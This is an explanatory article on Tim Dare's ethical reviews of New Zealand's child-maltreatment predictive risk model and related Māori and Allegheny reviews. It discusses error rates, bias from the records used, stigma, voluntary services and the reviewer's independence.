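# Tim Dare on fairness, bias and stigma in child-welfare risk models

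## Tim Dare's reviews and how a child-welfare risk model works

Tim Dare is a philosopher at the University of Auckland, New Zealand, who has reviewed the ethics of computer models that predict child maltreatment from government records. These predictive risk models estimate how likely each child is to have a particular event recorded, typically an agency's finding of abuse or neglect. They produce a risk score, often a rank from low to high, which an agency can use to choose which families to offer help or which reports to investigate. Because government agencies hold far more records on some families than on others, critics have asked whether the scores unfairly target poor, Māori and Black families.

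Dare trained and worked as a lawyer before earning a doctorate in philosophy, according to his profile at The Conversation, and he has written on lawyers' duties, vaccination and parents' rights over medical treatment. His work on risk models began in 2012, when he was asked to assess a tool for predicting maltreatment, as he recounts in the University of Auckland's *Helping government agencies treat people ethically*. This led to three reviews. Dare (2013), in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, assessed New Zealand's first model for the Ministry of Social Development and judged it ethically justified if the ministry acted on 17 recommendations, many of them about stigma and safeguards. He had told the ministry that he lacked the expertise and community standing to assess the cultural questions. The ministry therefore commissioned a separate report on the consequences for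 Māori (2013, updated 2015), which he wrote with five others. In 2017 he and Eileen Gambrill, of the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls to the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

### Building the Vulnerable Children model

Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist then at the University of Auckland, led the team behind the New Zealand model. *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012) used welfare benefit and child protection records that the ministry had linked and stripped of names. The study covered 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families began a spell on a benefit before the child turned two. About a third of all New Zealand children born in those years had come into contact with the benefit system by that age.

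The team constructed 224 variables from the linked records. These covered the child's own history with child protection, the histories of other children in the family, the caregivers' age and schooling, whether there was one caregiver or two, time spent on benefits, and whether the caregivers had come to the attention of child protection before they were 16. The team randomly assigned 70% of the children to a group for building the model and 30% to a group for testing it. They ran a stepwise probit regression on the larger group. This procedure estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from many variables at once and discards those that add too little, which left 132 variables. The outcome being predicted was a substantiated finding by age five, meaning that a social worker had gathered enough evidence to record neglect or emotional, physical or sexual abuse.

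Each new benefit spell produced a new score. A new spell could begin when, for instance, a partner moved in or the child went to another caregiver. The team ranked the spells by score and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. In the test group, 48% of children whose first spell fell in the top decile had a finding by age five, compared with about 2% of those in the lowest.

The area under the ROC curve, a broader measure of accuracy, was 76%. This means that, given a randomly chosen child who later had a finding and another who did not, the model would score the first child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Vaithianathan and colleagues called this "fair, approaching good" and likened it to mammography in women without symptoms.

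The model never went into service. According to *Not on My Watch!*, Ballantyne's (2021) social work thesis on the episode, the ministry next studied all newborns using five databases, then planned to score every new baby and track what happened. Anne Tolley, the incoming minister, stopped that plan in November 2014.

### What the error figures mean

Vaithianathan and colleagues suggested offering intensive help to families in the top two deciles. Applied to 10,000 New Zealand children, their rounded percentages give roughly this result:

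| | Finding by age five | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top two deciles) | 185 | 315 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 355 | 9,145 | 9,500 |
| Total | 540 | 9,460 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 200 of the 500 flagged children have a finding, and most children with a finding are not flagged. (The published capture rate, 37% of all findings, would put the top left figure nearer 200; the difference is rounding.) Similarly, the team's own annual estimate is that 3,284 children would be offered a service, of whom 1,211 would have a finding and 2,073 would not.

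Dare reports this as a "false positive rate of 63%", meaning that 315 of the 500 flagged children have no finding. The figure is correct, but statisticians normally use the term for the share of children without a finding who are flagged, which here is 315 out of 9,460, or about 3%. Dare is consistent when he compares the model with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, since his 75% for that test is also the share of positive results that are wrong.

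The choice of denominator matters a good deal for fairness. The 63% is the share of flagged children who will have no finding. The chance of being flagged when no finding will follow is a different figure, and it depends heavily on whether the family is on benefits, because only those families got scores. They had some 3,300 of the 10,000 children. Around 2,850 of those 3,300 would have no finding, and their chance of a mistaken flag is about 11%, compared with zero for children in families off benefits.

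### Where unfairness can enter

That gap comes from the choice of records. Of the children seen on a benefit by age two, 13% had a finding of maltreatment by age five, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Scoring benefit families covers 83% of all later findings, so the team thought this coverage was wide enough. The other 17% occur in families the model could not flag. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that this ties being on a benefit to being assessed for maltreatment, and both they and Dare wanted the records widened to include all children. Widening them would only partly help. Dare observes that families with little agency contact would still be under-represented among the high scores, because agencies know less about them.

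The outcome has a similar weakness. A finding requires someone to report the family, an agency to investigate and a social worker to reach a conclusion, so abuse that nobody reports never counts. If parents in two groups harm their children equally often, but doctors, neighbours and police report one group twice as readily, that group will have more findings, and a model fitted to those findings will rank its children as higher risk. Dare (2018), in *Tread carefully with big data ethics*, describes the same mechanism in American policing, where records link drug possession to ethnicity because officers stop young Black men more often than young white men. Ballantyne reports that the ministry, in its own follow-up study, recognised that treating contact with the system as a proxy for abuse was a considerable problem.

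Variables can also stand in for poverty or race without naming either. Time on a benefit is close to a direct measure of poverty. The caregivers' own childhood records are a less obvious example. If officials watched a community too closely a generation ago, the files they opened then can raise the scores of that community's children now. Vaithianathan and colleagues withheld the variables' weights, partly because they expected readers to misuse them in line with existing prejudices. That worry is reasonable, but without the weights, outsiders could not check how much any such variable counted or test the model for the stereotypes the team feared.

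Finally, scores can influence later records. A worker who knows that a family is in the top decile may watch it more closely (hyper-vigilance) and be more likely to see an ambiguous bruise as a sign of abuse (confirmation bias). The resulting finding will then seem to confirm the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues themselves wrote that if a high-risk family refused help and the agency responded by increasing its surveillance, the score might be "pre-empting maltreatment findings" instead of merely sorting families by risk.

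Testing on the held-back 30% catches none of these problems, because those children come from the same files as the other 70%. A model that accurately reproduces a skewed record will pass. The same difficulty affects Dare's 2018 position that evidence of reliability matters more than being able to explain how a system works. He gives the example of a digital thermometer, which a patient need not understand so long as it gives the right temperature. But a manufacturer can check a thermometer against a known temperature, while the modellers could check their predictions only against findings. Dare grants in the same piece that spotting improper correlations remains important, and that nobody yet knows how much transparency this requires.

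### Weighing and comparing

In the 2013 review, Dare weighs rights and consequences together and gives neither automatic priority. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, claims that override appeals to the general good. Dare replies that child protection has such claims on both sides, since a child's right to protection can conflict with a parent's right to privacy, and so they have to be weighed.

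Dare's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. When two rights conflict, a reviewer has to weigh one against the other. It does not follow that either may be weighed against something that is not a right, such as the efficient use of a budget. A defender of Dworkin could accept the first kind of weighing and refuse the second. The method also leaves the weights to the reviewer's judgement. In *The ethics of predictive risk modelling* (2015), Emily Keddell of the University of Otago largely agreed with Dare about what the harms were, including use of information without consent, loss of privacy and stigma, but found no clear evidence that the benefits outweighed them. Dare thought that good safeguards could reduce the harms and that the benefits could plausibly outweigh those that remained.

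Dare also points out that every earlier attempt to prevent maltreatment has missed children in danger, intruded on families who would never have harmed anyone, and stigmatised people. For him, the ethical question is therefore whether the model does better or worse than what agencies already do. He believed that the alternatives were "no better and quite probably worse", citing research in which statistical tools predicted harm to children more accurately than professional judgement.

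This comparison is useful because it disposes of objections that apply just as strongly to a social worker's hunch, and with the right data it could show that a model makes fewer mistakes overall. But there was little such data. Neither Dare nor the modellers compared the model with New Zealand social workers' judgements of the same children, and one of the comparisons in the 2012 report came from a teaching hospital, where staff predicted readmissions no better than chance.

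Even if a model clearly made fewer errors overall than social workers, it could still be wrong more often about one group than another. Checking this requires counting errors for each group, and Vaithianathan and colleagues broke their results down by type of maltreatment but not by ethnicity. A model that improves on an unfair practice may also still be unfair, though being less unfair can be a good reason to adopt it.

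Dare recommended keeping all the existing routes by which professionals refer families and adding the model to them. The ministry would therefore have been comparing the old system with the old system plus scores, a point Dare does not pursue. The old system's mistakes would remain unless the scores led staff to correct them, and the model would add mistakes of its own.

### How independent was the reviewer?

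The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an American campaign group, objects that Dare was too close to the modellers. Its *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare* (2018) criticises the Allegheny review, which press coverage had presented as independent, and likens Dare to a baseball umpire who helps to coach one of the teams. Vaithianathan had helped to design the Allegheny tool, and she and Dare had written papers together. NCCPR allows that Dare might still be objective, but argues that the county could have asked someone with no such ties, and suggests Keddell.

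The record confirms this closeness, which began before the Allegheny review. The 2012 report on the Vulnerable Children model lists Dare as a member of the project team, under the heading "Ethics", and as a co-author of its companion literature review. The report recommended a full ethical evaluation, which Dare then carried out. In 2014, also before the review, he published a paper with Vaithianathan and Irene de Haan, another member of the team, on whether reducing poverty is enough to prevent maltreatment. The paper is listed in *Our publications* by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which Vaithianathan co-directed. In December 2017 the centre's newsletter, *eNews*, announced a shared research grant, which came after the Allegheny review and so cannot have influenced it.

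Some facts lessen the concern about Dare's independence. International experts peer-reviewed his 2013 report, and the ministry published their comments. He also had a substantive disagreement with the modellers, advising against their proposal to fix the cut-off at the top two deciles. Readers can test his written arguments without knowing who his colleagues were. His independence matters more for the claims he took on trust, chiefly those about the model's predictive power. He states that he did not examine the technical case and assumed that the team's claims were accurate. An outsider might have assumed the same, but Dare was badly placed to do so because he was a member of the project team.

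The shared grant might have filled the gap on fairness. It came from the Marsden Fund, which supports academic research in New Zealand, and was worth $635,000 according to Scoop's *University of Auckland Celebrates $19.8 Million in Marsden Fund Awards*. Dare led the project and Vaithianathan was an associate investigator. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *An Ethical Framework for Social Policy Applications of Predictive Analytics*, the project ran from 2018 to 2020 and was meant to produce practical guidelines for policy makers, but the page links only to a radio interview. The centre's publication list, which runs to May 2021, includes one later paper with Dare as an author, on contact tracing for Covid-19. His entry at PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, shows no paper on fairness in predictive models. Such lists can be incomplete, and the guidelines may exist.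 Dare's demonstrable output in those years was the 2018 article on reliability and a 2020 lecture, advertised by The Big Q, on transparency and explainability.

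## New Zealand's first model: benefit recipients, stigma and voluntary help

The Vulnerable Children model scored only children whose families were on a welfare benefit. A poll from early 2013 had identified benefit recipients as the group that suffered the most discrimination in New Zealand. In the 2013 review, Dare worried that the model would "capture and reinforce" this stigma, and that the extra pressure and isolation might even contribute to maltreatment.

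The model scored children, but most of its variables described adults. According to the New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse's summary, *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015), 45% of the 132 variables concerned the main caregiver, 37% the caregiver's partner, and 18% children.

### Would wider data remove the bias?

The ministry was already looking into a version built on registered births, which would cover 94% of live-born children, or more than 60,000 a year. Dare wanted the model widened in this way. He also asked to keep the referral routes, which could still bring in a child with a low score or none.

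When the model uses data from more sources, families who don't receive benefits can get high scores too. But Dare thought benefit recipients would "inevitably" be over-represented among high-scoring families, whatever databases the ministry added.

The ministry's later work supports him. *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems* (Keddell, 2016) describes a second model, which covered all births from 2000 to 2012 and added data on parents' criminal sentences. Its three strongest predictors were the length of time on a benefit, a parent's own childhood contact with child protection, and findings about other children in the family. So poverty still counted heavily, even though the data now included every family.

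The second model was also less accurate. Of the 5% of children with the highest scores, 31.6% had a finding by age five, compared with 37% for about the same share of children in the first model. The second model covered more children, but a larger share of its flags were mistaken.

The modellers also tried health records but dropped them because they did not improve the predictions. Keddell's *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) treats this as a warning sign. Premature birth, poor mental health and substance abuse are well-known risk factors for abuse, so if they add nothing, the model may be tracking which families the agencies watch. A more innocent explanation is that health records overlap with the benefit and child protection files, and the omission alone cannot show which explanation is right.

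### How a score can stigmatise

People normally bear the burdens of wrongdoing after they have done something wrong. A high score can place such burdens on a parent who has harmed nobody, because she resembles parents whose children later had findings of maltreatment. Dare found this hard to justify, particularly because most flagged families would never have a finding.

Many of the harms would also come from false beliefs. Dare compares this to the stigma around HIV, which led people to shun patients who posed little or no risk to them in everyday contact. A neighbour who hears that a family is "high risk" may likewise assume that the parents are violent. Dare insists that policy makers must count this harm in full, even if they think the prejudice is baseless and do not feel responsible for it. The ministry could not excuse itself by saying that its statistics were accurate and that other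 people had misread them, because parents would still lose friends over the misunderstanding.

A label can also make the predicted event more likely. Fear of rejection led some people with HIV to hide their condition and avoid treatment, which put them and their partners at greater risk. A struggling parent might stay away from a nurse for similar reasons. Professionals may also treat a family differently once they know about the label.

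Finally, the label would often apply to people who already faced stigma. Dare thought this created a particular duty of care towards benefit recipients.

### Dare's replies

Dare first repeats his comparison with existing practice, which also stigmatises families. This is a fair point against anyone who treats stigma as a new problem. But a score applies a general association to a named family, which a newspaper story about poverty and abuse does not do.

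He then turns to John Stuart Mill, who held that a state may compel people only to prevent harm to others. Mill allowed governments to act before a crime, but warned that they could easily abuse this power, since almost any freedom can be made to look like an opportunity for wrongdoing. Dare concludes that prevention is legitimate if it uses the least intrusive means that will work, and that more intrusive measures require a reasonable belief that they are necessary to prevent serious harm. He claims only that burdens on innocent families do not, by themselves, rule out the model.

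Mill's principle could justify some of these burdens, such as an unwelcome visit that protects a child, but it cannot justify the damage to a family's reputation when a score leaks, because that damage protects nobody.

Although a score can feed confirmation bias, Dare suggests that it could also help social workers check their own assumptions about "what sort of people" harm children. This would work best if they formed a view before seeing the score, but none of his 17 recommendations requires that order. In a footnote, he warns that if a flagged family receives help and no finding follows, staff may credit the help, even though there might have been no finding without it. Staff could then take either outcome as confirmation, because a finding would seem to prove the score right and the lack of one would seem to prove that the service worked.

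### Why the use of a score matters more

Since any model will make mistakes, Dare puts most weight on what happens to the families it wrongly flags. He compares the model with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is somewhat less accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 67% compared with the model's 76%. The two differ more in what follows a positive result, which for the blood test is usually a biopsy.

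Dare cites estimates by the United States Preventive Services Task Force for 1,000 men screened for prostate cancer over a decade. Between 100 and 120 would have a biopsy because of a false alarm, and about a third of the men who had a biopsy would suffer at least moderately unpleasant symptoms. Doctors would diagnose cancer in 110 men, about 50 of whom would have complications from treatment. Screening would prevent at most one death from the disease.

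A family wrongly offered home visits has much less to lose. It may even benefit, since parents whose children are safe and loved can still have trouble with work or alcohol and welcome some support. But the comparison favours the model only if a high score leads to an offer of help. If a high score leads to an investigation, a mistaken flag does far more harm, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

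For the same reason, Dare separates screening from assessment and response. A screening test picks out people who probably have a condition, and a doctor then makes the diagnosis. In child protection, the model would pick out families, a social worker would assess each one, and the agency would decide what to offer. Dare concedes that no test like a biopsy can confirm the model's prediction, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet, and he suggests that screening for heart disease risk is a closer parallel. That parallel is also imperfect, because a technician can repeat a cholesterol test without knowing the first result, whereas a social worker would usually know that the family had been flagged.

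Dare also checks the model against ten principles for medical screening that the World Health Organization published in 1968. He uses a version that Vaithianathan, who led the modelling team, helped adapt for risk models. He finds the model "largely compliant", but has doubts about whether the public would accept it, whether social services have enough capacity and whether the available help works.

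The last doubt is the most serious. Some people argue that an agency that knows a child is at risk must be able to help. Dare replies that a child gains nothing if the agency doesn't know about the risk. He thinks screening needs an effective service because screening itself does harm, which the service has to make up for.

The evidence Dare reviews is thin. The Nurse Family Partnership, an American programme of home visits to low-income first-time mothers, reduced abuse by 48% over 15 years, but researchers could test this at only one site. In New Zealand's Early Start programme, parents reported less harsh punishment, but their recorded contact with child protection did not differ from a comparison group's. Dare decides that the principle is met, partly because home visits improve parenting and children's home environment more generally. His conclusion is generous, since preventing maltreatment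 was the reason for accepting the stigma.

### Why help should be voluntary

Dare recommended that families be free to refuse help. Social workers widely believe that people resist help when it is forced on them. Some studies report good results from compulsory treatment, but mostly for people under court orders.

A court order also has a legal basis that a score lacks. A court restricts people's liberty after establishing that they have broken a legal standard, and they can hear and answer the case against them. Dare points out that the civil courts' test of "more likely than not" concerns whether a wrong has already happened, so a prediction cannot meet it, however accurate the model. The top decile's 48% rate of findings looks close to that threshold, but his argument does not depend on the rate staying below 50%. He also reports that slightly more than half of the children in that decile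 had a finding by age seven.

Compulsion may drive families away, too. Dare recalls that the parents of three-year-old Liam Williams-Holloway took him into hiding to avoid cancer treatment. Minority groups are over-represented among benefit recipients, so they would also be over-represented among those compelled, often by professionals who do not understand their culture well.

These are good reasons, but voluntary help has drawbacks. The modellers assumed that half of the families would accept and that the service would prevent 46% of the findings that would otherwise follow. The top two deciles contain 37% of all findings, so the programme would prevent about 9% of the national total. Even this estimate assumes that the families who accept are at as much risk as those who refuse. All the flagged families would be exposed to stigma, including the half who would not receive the service.

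It is also unclear how freely families could refuse help. None of the 17 recommendations covers what an agency should do when a family refuses, although the modellers had warned about increased surveillance in such cases. The offer might come from the ministry that pays the family's benefit. Dare recognises this kind of pressure elsewhere in the review, noting that people applying for benefits are "hardly in a position to haggle" over how officials use their information. His recommendation would have been much stronger with a rule that refusal has no consequences.

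The ministry soon turned to a different use for the model. On *Predictive Modelling*, a government research page on The Hub, it repeated Dare's favourable conclusion and announced that it would test the model on past reports of abuse or neglect, to see whether scores could improve decisions about new reports. Dare had designed his safeguards mainly for offers of help that could be made to families without anyone having reported them, whereas parents cannot decline to be the subject of a report.

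### The safeguards

Many of the 17 recommendations respond to particular harms:

| Harm | What Dare asked the ministry to do |
|---|---|
| The records cover some families better than others | Widen the databases; keep existing referral routes |
| Staff treat a mistaken flag as fact | Teach them about the model's errors and confirmation bias; leave room for experienced staff to use their judgement |
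| The label spreads | Give access only to trained senior staff; share little detail; impose a duty of confidentiality |
| People assume the parents have done wrong | Stress in training that they have not; explain the model carefully to the media |
| Families bear burdens before any wrong | Keep help voluntary, supportive and as limited as possible |
| Visible help marks a family out | Make dealings with flagged families look like those with any other family |

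Training and media work can correct false beliefs, but Dare notes that some stigma, racism in particular, may come from feelings that education does not easily change. Limits on who learns of a score, and on what happens next, are therefore more dependable safeguards.

In *Reflections on ethical use of PRM at the frontline*, De Haan suggests making extra help look ordinary by introducing it through services that every family uses. New Zealand has one such service, Well Child/Tamariki Ora, whose nurses and health workers see children from birth to age five. But Dare feared that families would be less willing to see these nurses if the service took on intensive work against maltreatment.

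### Should families know their scores?

Discretion also conflicts with families' interest in knowing what the government has concluded about them. Dare considers giving social workers a full file, a list of names and scores, or only a list of names. He prefers the least detail that still lets them help, and says the authorities must justify anything more. If the help also looks like what other families receive, a family may never learn that a score prompted it.

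Benefit application forms stated that the ministry could use applicants' information for the "care and protection needs of children". One of Dare's referees doubted that applicants understood this to include classifying them as a high risk to their children. Dare agreed that they probably did not, though he thought they might consent if someone explained the plan and its safeguards. He concluded that the forms were not safe evidence of informed consent, but none of his recommendations requires the ministry to tell families that it scores them.

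*Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* argues that families have a right to know at least how officials have interpreted their score, and to challenge it if they think it is wrong. De Haan gives a reason for caution, asking what might happen if a family learns that it has a high score and the father is violent towards the mother.

Most of the conflict disappears once it is clear who a score is being kept from. Stigma comes mainly from what neighbours, junior staff and journalists know. Dare's arguments for secrecy apply to them, but give little reason to keep a score from the parents themselves. His contrast with the courts supports telling parents, since a court's decision is fair partly because people can hear the claims against them and reply. The ministry could tell all parents that scoring takes place and let them see and dispute their own results, except where disclosure would endanger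 someone. Families would then also know why they were being offered help, and their acceptance means little without that knowledge.

### Do the findings measure abuse?

Emily Keddell's main criticism is about the recorded findings the model learns from, and none of the safeguards on the use of scores can address it. She gathers evidence suggesting that agencies miss abuse more often in some groups than in others. If they missed it equally often in every group, the model would overlook many children but could still rank groups fairly.

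Whether a report becomes a finding depends partly on where the family lives. In a 2015 post on the blog Reimagining Social Work, Keddell cited rates ranging from 5% to 48% across local child protection offices. Differences between the families might explain some of this variation, but *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* reports that in the ministry's second study, the office was the fourth strongest of 15 predictors even after the researchers controlled for the other variables.

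Having a past record also makes a new one more likely. The same article describes research on adults who had been abused or neglected as children. Agencies received more reports about them as parents than about similar adults without that history, but they did not themselves report committing more physical or sexual abuse. This matters because a parent's own childhood record was among the strongest predictors in the second model. American research on detained teenagers also found uneven recording. Similar shares of white and Black teenagers said they had been abused (86% and 83%), but court records showed abuse for 12% of the white teenagers and 19% of the Black teenagers.

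Keddell accepts that poverty raises the risk of abuse by putting parents under stress, but she argues that the records exaggerate the difference between poor families and others, because poor families meet more of the people who make reports. She thinks better data would be hard to get, since most abuse happens at home and measuring it fully would take extreme surveillance. She also accepts that social workers' decisions can be biased, but she worries that a model repeats these biases while appearing objective.

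Dare acknowledges that findings capture only some maltreatment. His comparison with existing practice answers part of the criticism, since social workers' judgements are open to the same distortions, but his emphasis on how the model is used answers it better. If a high score leads only to an offer of support, the model has to find families who would gain from it, which does not require measuring abuse accurately. Years on a benefit or a childhood in contact with child protection are reasonable signs that a family would gain from support. Keddell herself describes the families reported to child protection as mainly "high-needs" rather than high-risk. Better-off families whose abuse goes unrecorded would still miss out, though other referral routes might reach some of them.

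But this answer weakens the case for predicting maltreatment at all. If the model is finding need, the ministry could build it to predict need and avoid telling staff that certain parents are likely to harm their children. Dare moves in this direction when he cites a European review that preferred "high priority for services" to "high risk". A new label would help only if the agency also stopped treating the score as a prediction of abuse.

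### Is reducing poverty enough?

In her Reimagining Social Work post, Keddell argued that asking which families will become abusive is the wrong question. She wanted the government to tackle known risk factors directly, for instance by reducing poverty and improving drug treatment. The Child Poverty Action Group (2013) had similarly complained that the government's White Paper, the policy document that promoted the model, failed to reflect many submissions on the role of poverty in maltreatment.

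Dare, Vaithianathan and De Haan (2014), in *Addressing Child Maltreatment in New Zealand*, respond to Jonathan Boston's proposals for reducing child poverty. They agree that the proposals might be expected to reduce maltreatment too. But Boston saw financial and political obstacles, including the lack of agreement between parties, so they think it prudent to consider other measures. This is a reasonable case for acting on maltreatment while poverty persists. It does not address Keddell's point about measurement, and the intensive services that a model requires also need money and political support.

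Dare also argued in 2013 that giving every family intensive help would spend most of the money on children at no elevated risk and intrude on their parents for no reason. This argument is persuasive for home visits but much less so for income support, which can go to poor families without anyone judging their parenting and is worth having whether or not it prevents abuse.

Dare's position does not require a choice between the two, and he asked the ministry to keep its universal services. The risk is that governments will choose targeting anyway, because it is cheaper. Nazari, Oleson and De Haan (2024), in *Problematizing Child Maltreatment*, examined eight key New Zealand policy documents and found that they mainly treated maltreatment as a matter of individual children and risk. The model never went into service, so it cannot have caused this, but the finding supports Keddell's worry about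 where such policies direct attention.

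## The review of what risk scores would mean for Māori families

Dare did not feel qualified to judge the cultural questions. A second review, *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling to Identify New-born Children* (2013), covered them. Anton Blank, Fiona Cram and Barry Smith wrote it with three people from the team behind the first model, Dare, Irene de Haan and Rhema Vaithianathan, so it was only partly independent of the modellers.

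The authors used Te Ara Tika, guidelines that a group of Māori experts wrote in 2010, mainly for researchers and ethics committees. The guidelines set out four principles: whakapapa (relationships), tika (a design that is right for the situation), manaakitanga (care and respect for people) and mana (justice and equity). Each principle has three levels. For whakapapa, the minimum standard is to consult Māori, and good practice is to involve them in designing the project.

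Best practice requires Māori governance and control. Blank and colleagues left this level out because it was unobtainable for a model run by a government department. That was realistic, but it meant they did not assess whether a Māori organisation should run the model instead. They also applied the principle of mana to the whānau, or extended family, whereas the guidelines start from the individual. Focusing on the whānau suits decisions about a newborn, but it makes it harder to see when a child's interests conflict with the family's.

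### Did the model flag too many Māori children?

The ministry had tried out its second model, which covered all births, on children born in 2007. It published the results in *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014). Ethnicity was not one of the model's variables, but the ministry could check it against birth registrations:

| | Māori share, where ethnicity was known |
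|---|---|
| All children | 28% |
| Children with a finding by age two | 61% |
| The 3,000 children with the highest scores | 69% |

Blank and colleagues describe the 61% in one place as findings by age two and in another as findings by age five. The ministry's table uses age two.

These figures imply that the model would flag about 11% of Māori children and 2% of others. About 69% of all flagged children had no finding by age five, so most of the mistaken flags would involve Māori families, even though the model's flags were correct somewhat more often for Māori children than overall.

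The gap between 61% and 69% does not prove that the scores exaggerated the risk to Māori children. Suppose that 100 children, all Māori, each have a 40% chance of a finding, and that another 900, half of them Māori, each have a 5% chance. If the scores are accurate for every child, an agency that flags the riskiest 100 will flag only Māori children, although Māori children account for about 74% of the expected findings. The other findings are spread thinly among the 900 low-risk children, who fall below the cut-off.

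The comparison also cannot detect bias in the findings, because it uses them as the standard. If uneven reporting had raised the Māori share of findings to 61%, a model whose flagged cases were also 61% Māori would look fair while repeating the bias.

The ministry acknowledged that it did not know whether the 61% reflected the true share, and said that research was under way. It cited American and Canadian studies, though neither set settles the question for New Zealand. The American studies largely attributed Black children's higher rate of contact with child protection to real differences in maltreatment, linked to poverty. In the Canadian studies, agencies with a larger share of Aboriginal cases placed children in care more often, which might indicate bias.

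### A separate model for Māori children

The ministry's proposed remedy was to build one model for Māori children and another for everyone else. It would then flag the children with the highest scores in each model, in proportion to the two groups' shares of known maltreatment. In a test, this was slightly less accurate than using a single model. Of the children flagged, 30.1% had a finding of maltreatment by age five, compared with 30.7% under the single model.

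But this remedy treats the 61% as the correct share, so it would keep any bias in the findings. It could also leave other groups over-represented. Children in families on a benefit made up 92% of the top 3,000 but 79% of those with findings by age two. The ministry found that correcting one imbalance could worsen another, and thought it unlikely that any solution would remove them all. The ministry would also often have to infer children's ethnicity from their parents', because about a third of the highest-scored children had no birth registration at three months.

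The ministry had rejected health records because they barely improved the predictions, but adding them would have made a considerable difference to which families the model flagged. The Māori share of flagged children would have fallen from 69% to 66%, and the share whose caregivers had a child protection record of their own would have risen from 57% to 70%.

### More help or more watching?

Blank and colleagues saw an argument for targeting. If an agency gives extra help to the families with the highest scores, more of that help will go to Māori. Universal services, by contrast, can favour low-risk families over those with greater needs.

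This argument assumes that there is a service to offer and that it works for Māori. The authors found few evaluations. Incredible Years, a parenting programme, had helped Māori children, though some of the benefits appeared smaller than for other children. The model would also put roughly 2,000 Māori newborns a year in the high-risk group, and serving them could take up the entire Māori workforce for preventive services, leaving nobody for other Māori babies. Without enough services, families would be exposed to the stigma and receive no benefit.

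The authors saw hyper-vigilance as the main danger. Closer watching can also raise a family's later scores. For example, social workers might visit a Māori mother more often because her baby has a high score, and record neglect that would have gone unseen in another home. That finding can raise the score of her next child and, years later, the scores of the baby's own children, because the model counts the records of siblings and parents.

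If the ministry then rebuilds the model from the new records, the model will be trained on findings that its earlier scores helped to produce. The ministry called this a "ratchet" effect and warned that it could also leave children in other groups without enough attention.

A separate Māori model would not prevent hyper-vigilance. Blank and colleagues pointed out that it could occur even if the model flagged Māori in proportion to their share of findings, because it comes from what social workers do after a flag. They also recognised that closer watching is beneficial when it uncovers real harm, and that this benefit too would go disproportionately to Māori. But a rise in findings looks the same whether staff are discovering more abuse or applying a lower threshold to families they already suspect.

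### Shame beyond the household

Dare's first review dealt mainly with the stigma that falls on flagged parents and benefit recipients. Blank and colleagues added that publicity about a child abuse case can shame the whole whānau, hapū (a group of related whānau) or iwi (tribe) associated with the abuser. Their evidence was anecdotal, and they hoped the model would prevent some of these cases. But the model could also add to collective shame if newspapers reported that most "high-risk" babies were Māori. Keeping individual scores confidential, one of Dare's main safeguards, would not prevent such reports.

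Families may also see a social worker's visit as part of a longer history in which the state removed Māori children and eroded Māori culture. A young mother who has done nothing wrong may fear an offer of help because of what happened to her grandparents. Dare had recommended telling staff that a high score does not mean guilt, but that would not remove her fear.

### Blackstock's peer review

Cindy Blackstock, an Indigenous scholar at the First Nations Child and Family Caring Society of Canada, made the point about child removal when she peer-reviewed a draft. The authors used her sentence almost word for word and thanked an unnamed referee. Blackstock (2013), in *An Analysis of the Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling*, also warned that child welfare services often treat structural problems as "parental deficits". For example, a family in a damp, overcrowded house may need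 better housing, but an agency may record neglect and send the parents on a course. The authors included this warning in their recommendations, along with her advice to develop the services at the same time as the model.

They also adopted Blackstock's example of the Family Unification Program in the United States, which gives families housing vouchers so that their children can stay out of foster care or return from it. She reported that $15 million in vouchers had kept 7,500 children out of foster care or brought them home from it, and had saved more than $130 million. These figures need checking, since vouchers could be worth up to about $14,000 per family, and $15 million would fund only about 1,070 vouchers at that value.

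Other points had less effect. Blackstock questioned using one score for every kind of maltreatment, because neglect is much more closely tied to poverty than physical abuse is. Blank and colleagues cited the modellers' finding that separate models offered little gain in accuracy, but a social worker who sees a single high score still cannot tell whether it reflects poverty or violence.

She also observed that the model did not appear to count anything that protects children, such as a strong cultural identity. The published review does not address this. Suzanne Pitama (2013) of the University of Otago, who also commented on the draft, thought the draft showed the risk to the Māori community but not that the model would reduce the risk to the children in greatest danger.

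### Consultation and control

The authors' recommendations were mostly about what should happen before any launch:

- The ministry should consult Māori widely once it has a firm proposal, and give iwi a chance to validate the model.
- It should study which services and staff vulnerable Māori families lack.
- Māori should help to design and deliver the checks and services that follow a high score.
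- Those services should not treat poverty or poor housing as a parent's failing.

The review also calls for Māori governance of the tool, through seats on the groups overseeing it or through a separate Māori body. It raises the possibility of helping whole neighbourhoods with many high-risk families, or of using scores to find families who need stronger links with their whānau and iwi.

If the ministry consulted Māori too early, they would have nothing definite to respond to, but if it consulted them too late, officials might be reluctant to change a finished design. Waiting for a firm proposal was sensible as long as Māori could still reject it. Blackstock had asked for free, prior and informed consent, a standard in the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights. Blank and colleagues wrote that Māori needed to determine whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and mentioned the consent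 of iwi authorities, but their formal recommendations do not give Māori a veto, so a ministry could consult them and go ahead even if they objected.

They also did not conclude that the model was justified, because they thought the evidence was not yet available. The ministry's summary on The Hub nevertheless presented Dare's favourable verdict as the conclusion of all three reports: his first review, the Māori review and the feasibility study.

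### How the plan ended

The first official advice Anne Tolley received as minister for social development was the ministry's plan for testing and trialling the model, according to ANZSOG's *Governing by the Algorithm* (2022). The January 2015 update of the Māori review still described a trial as the next stage, although Tolley had stopped the plan two months earlier.

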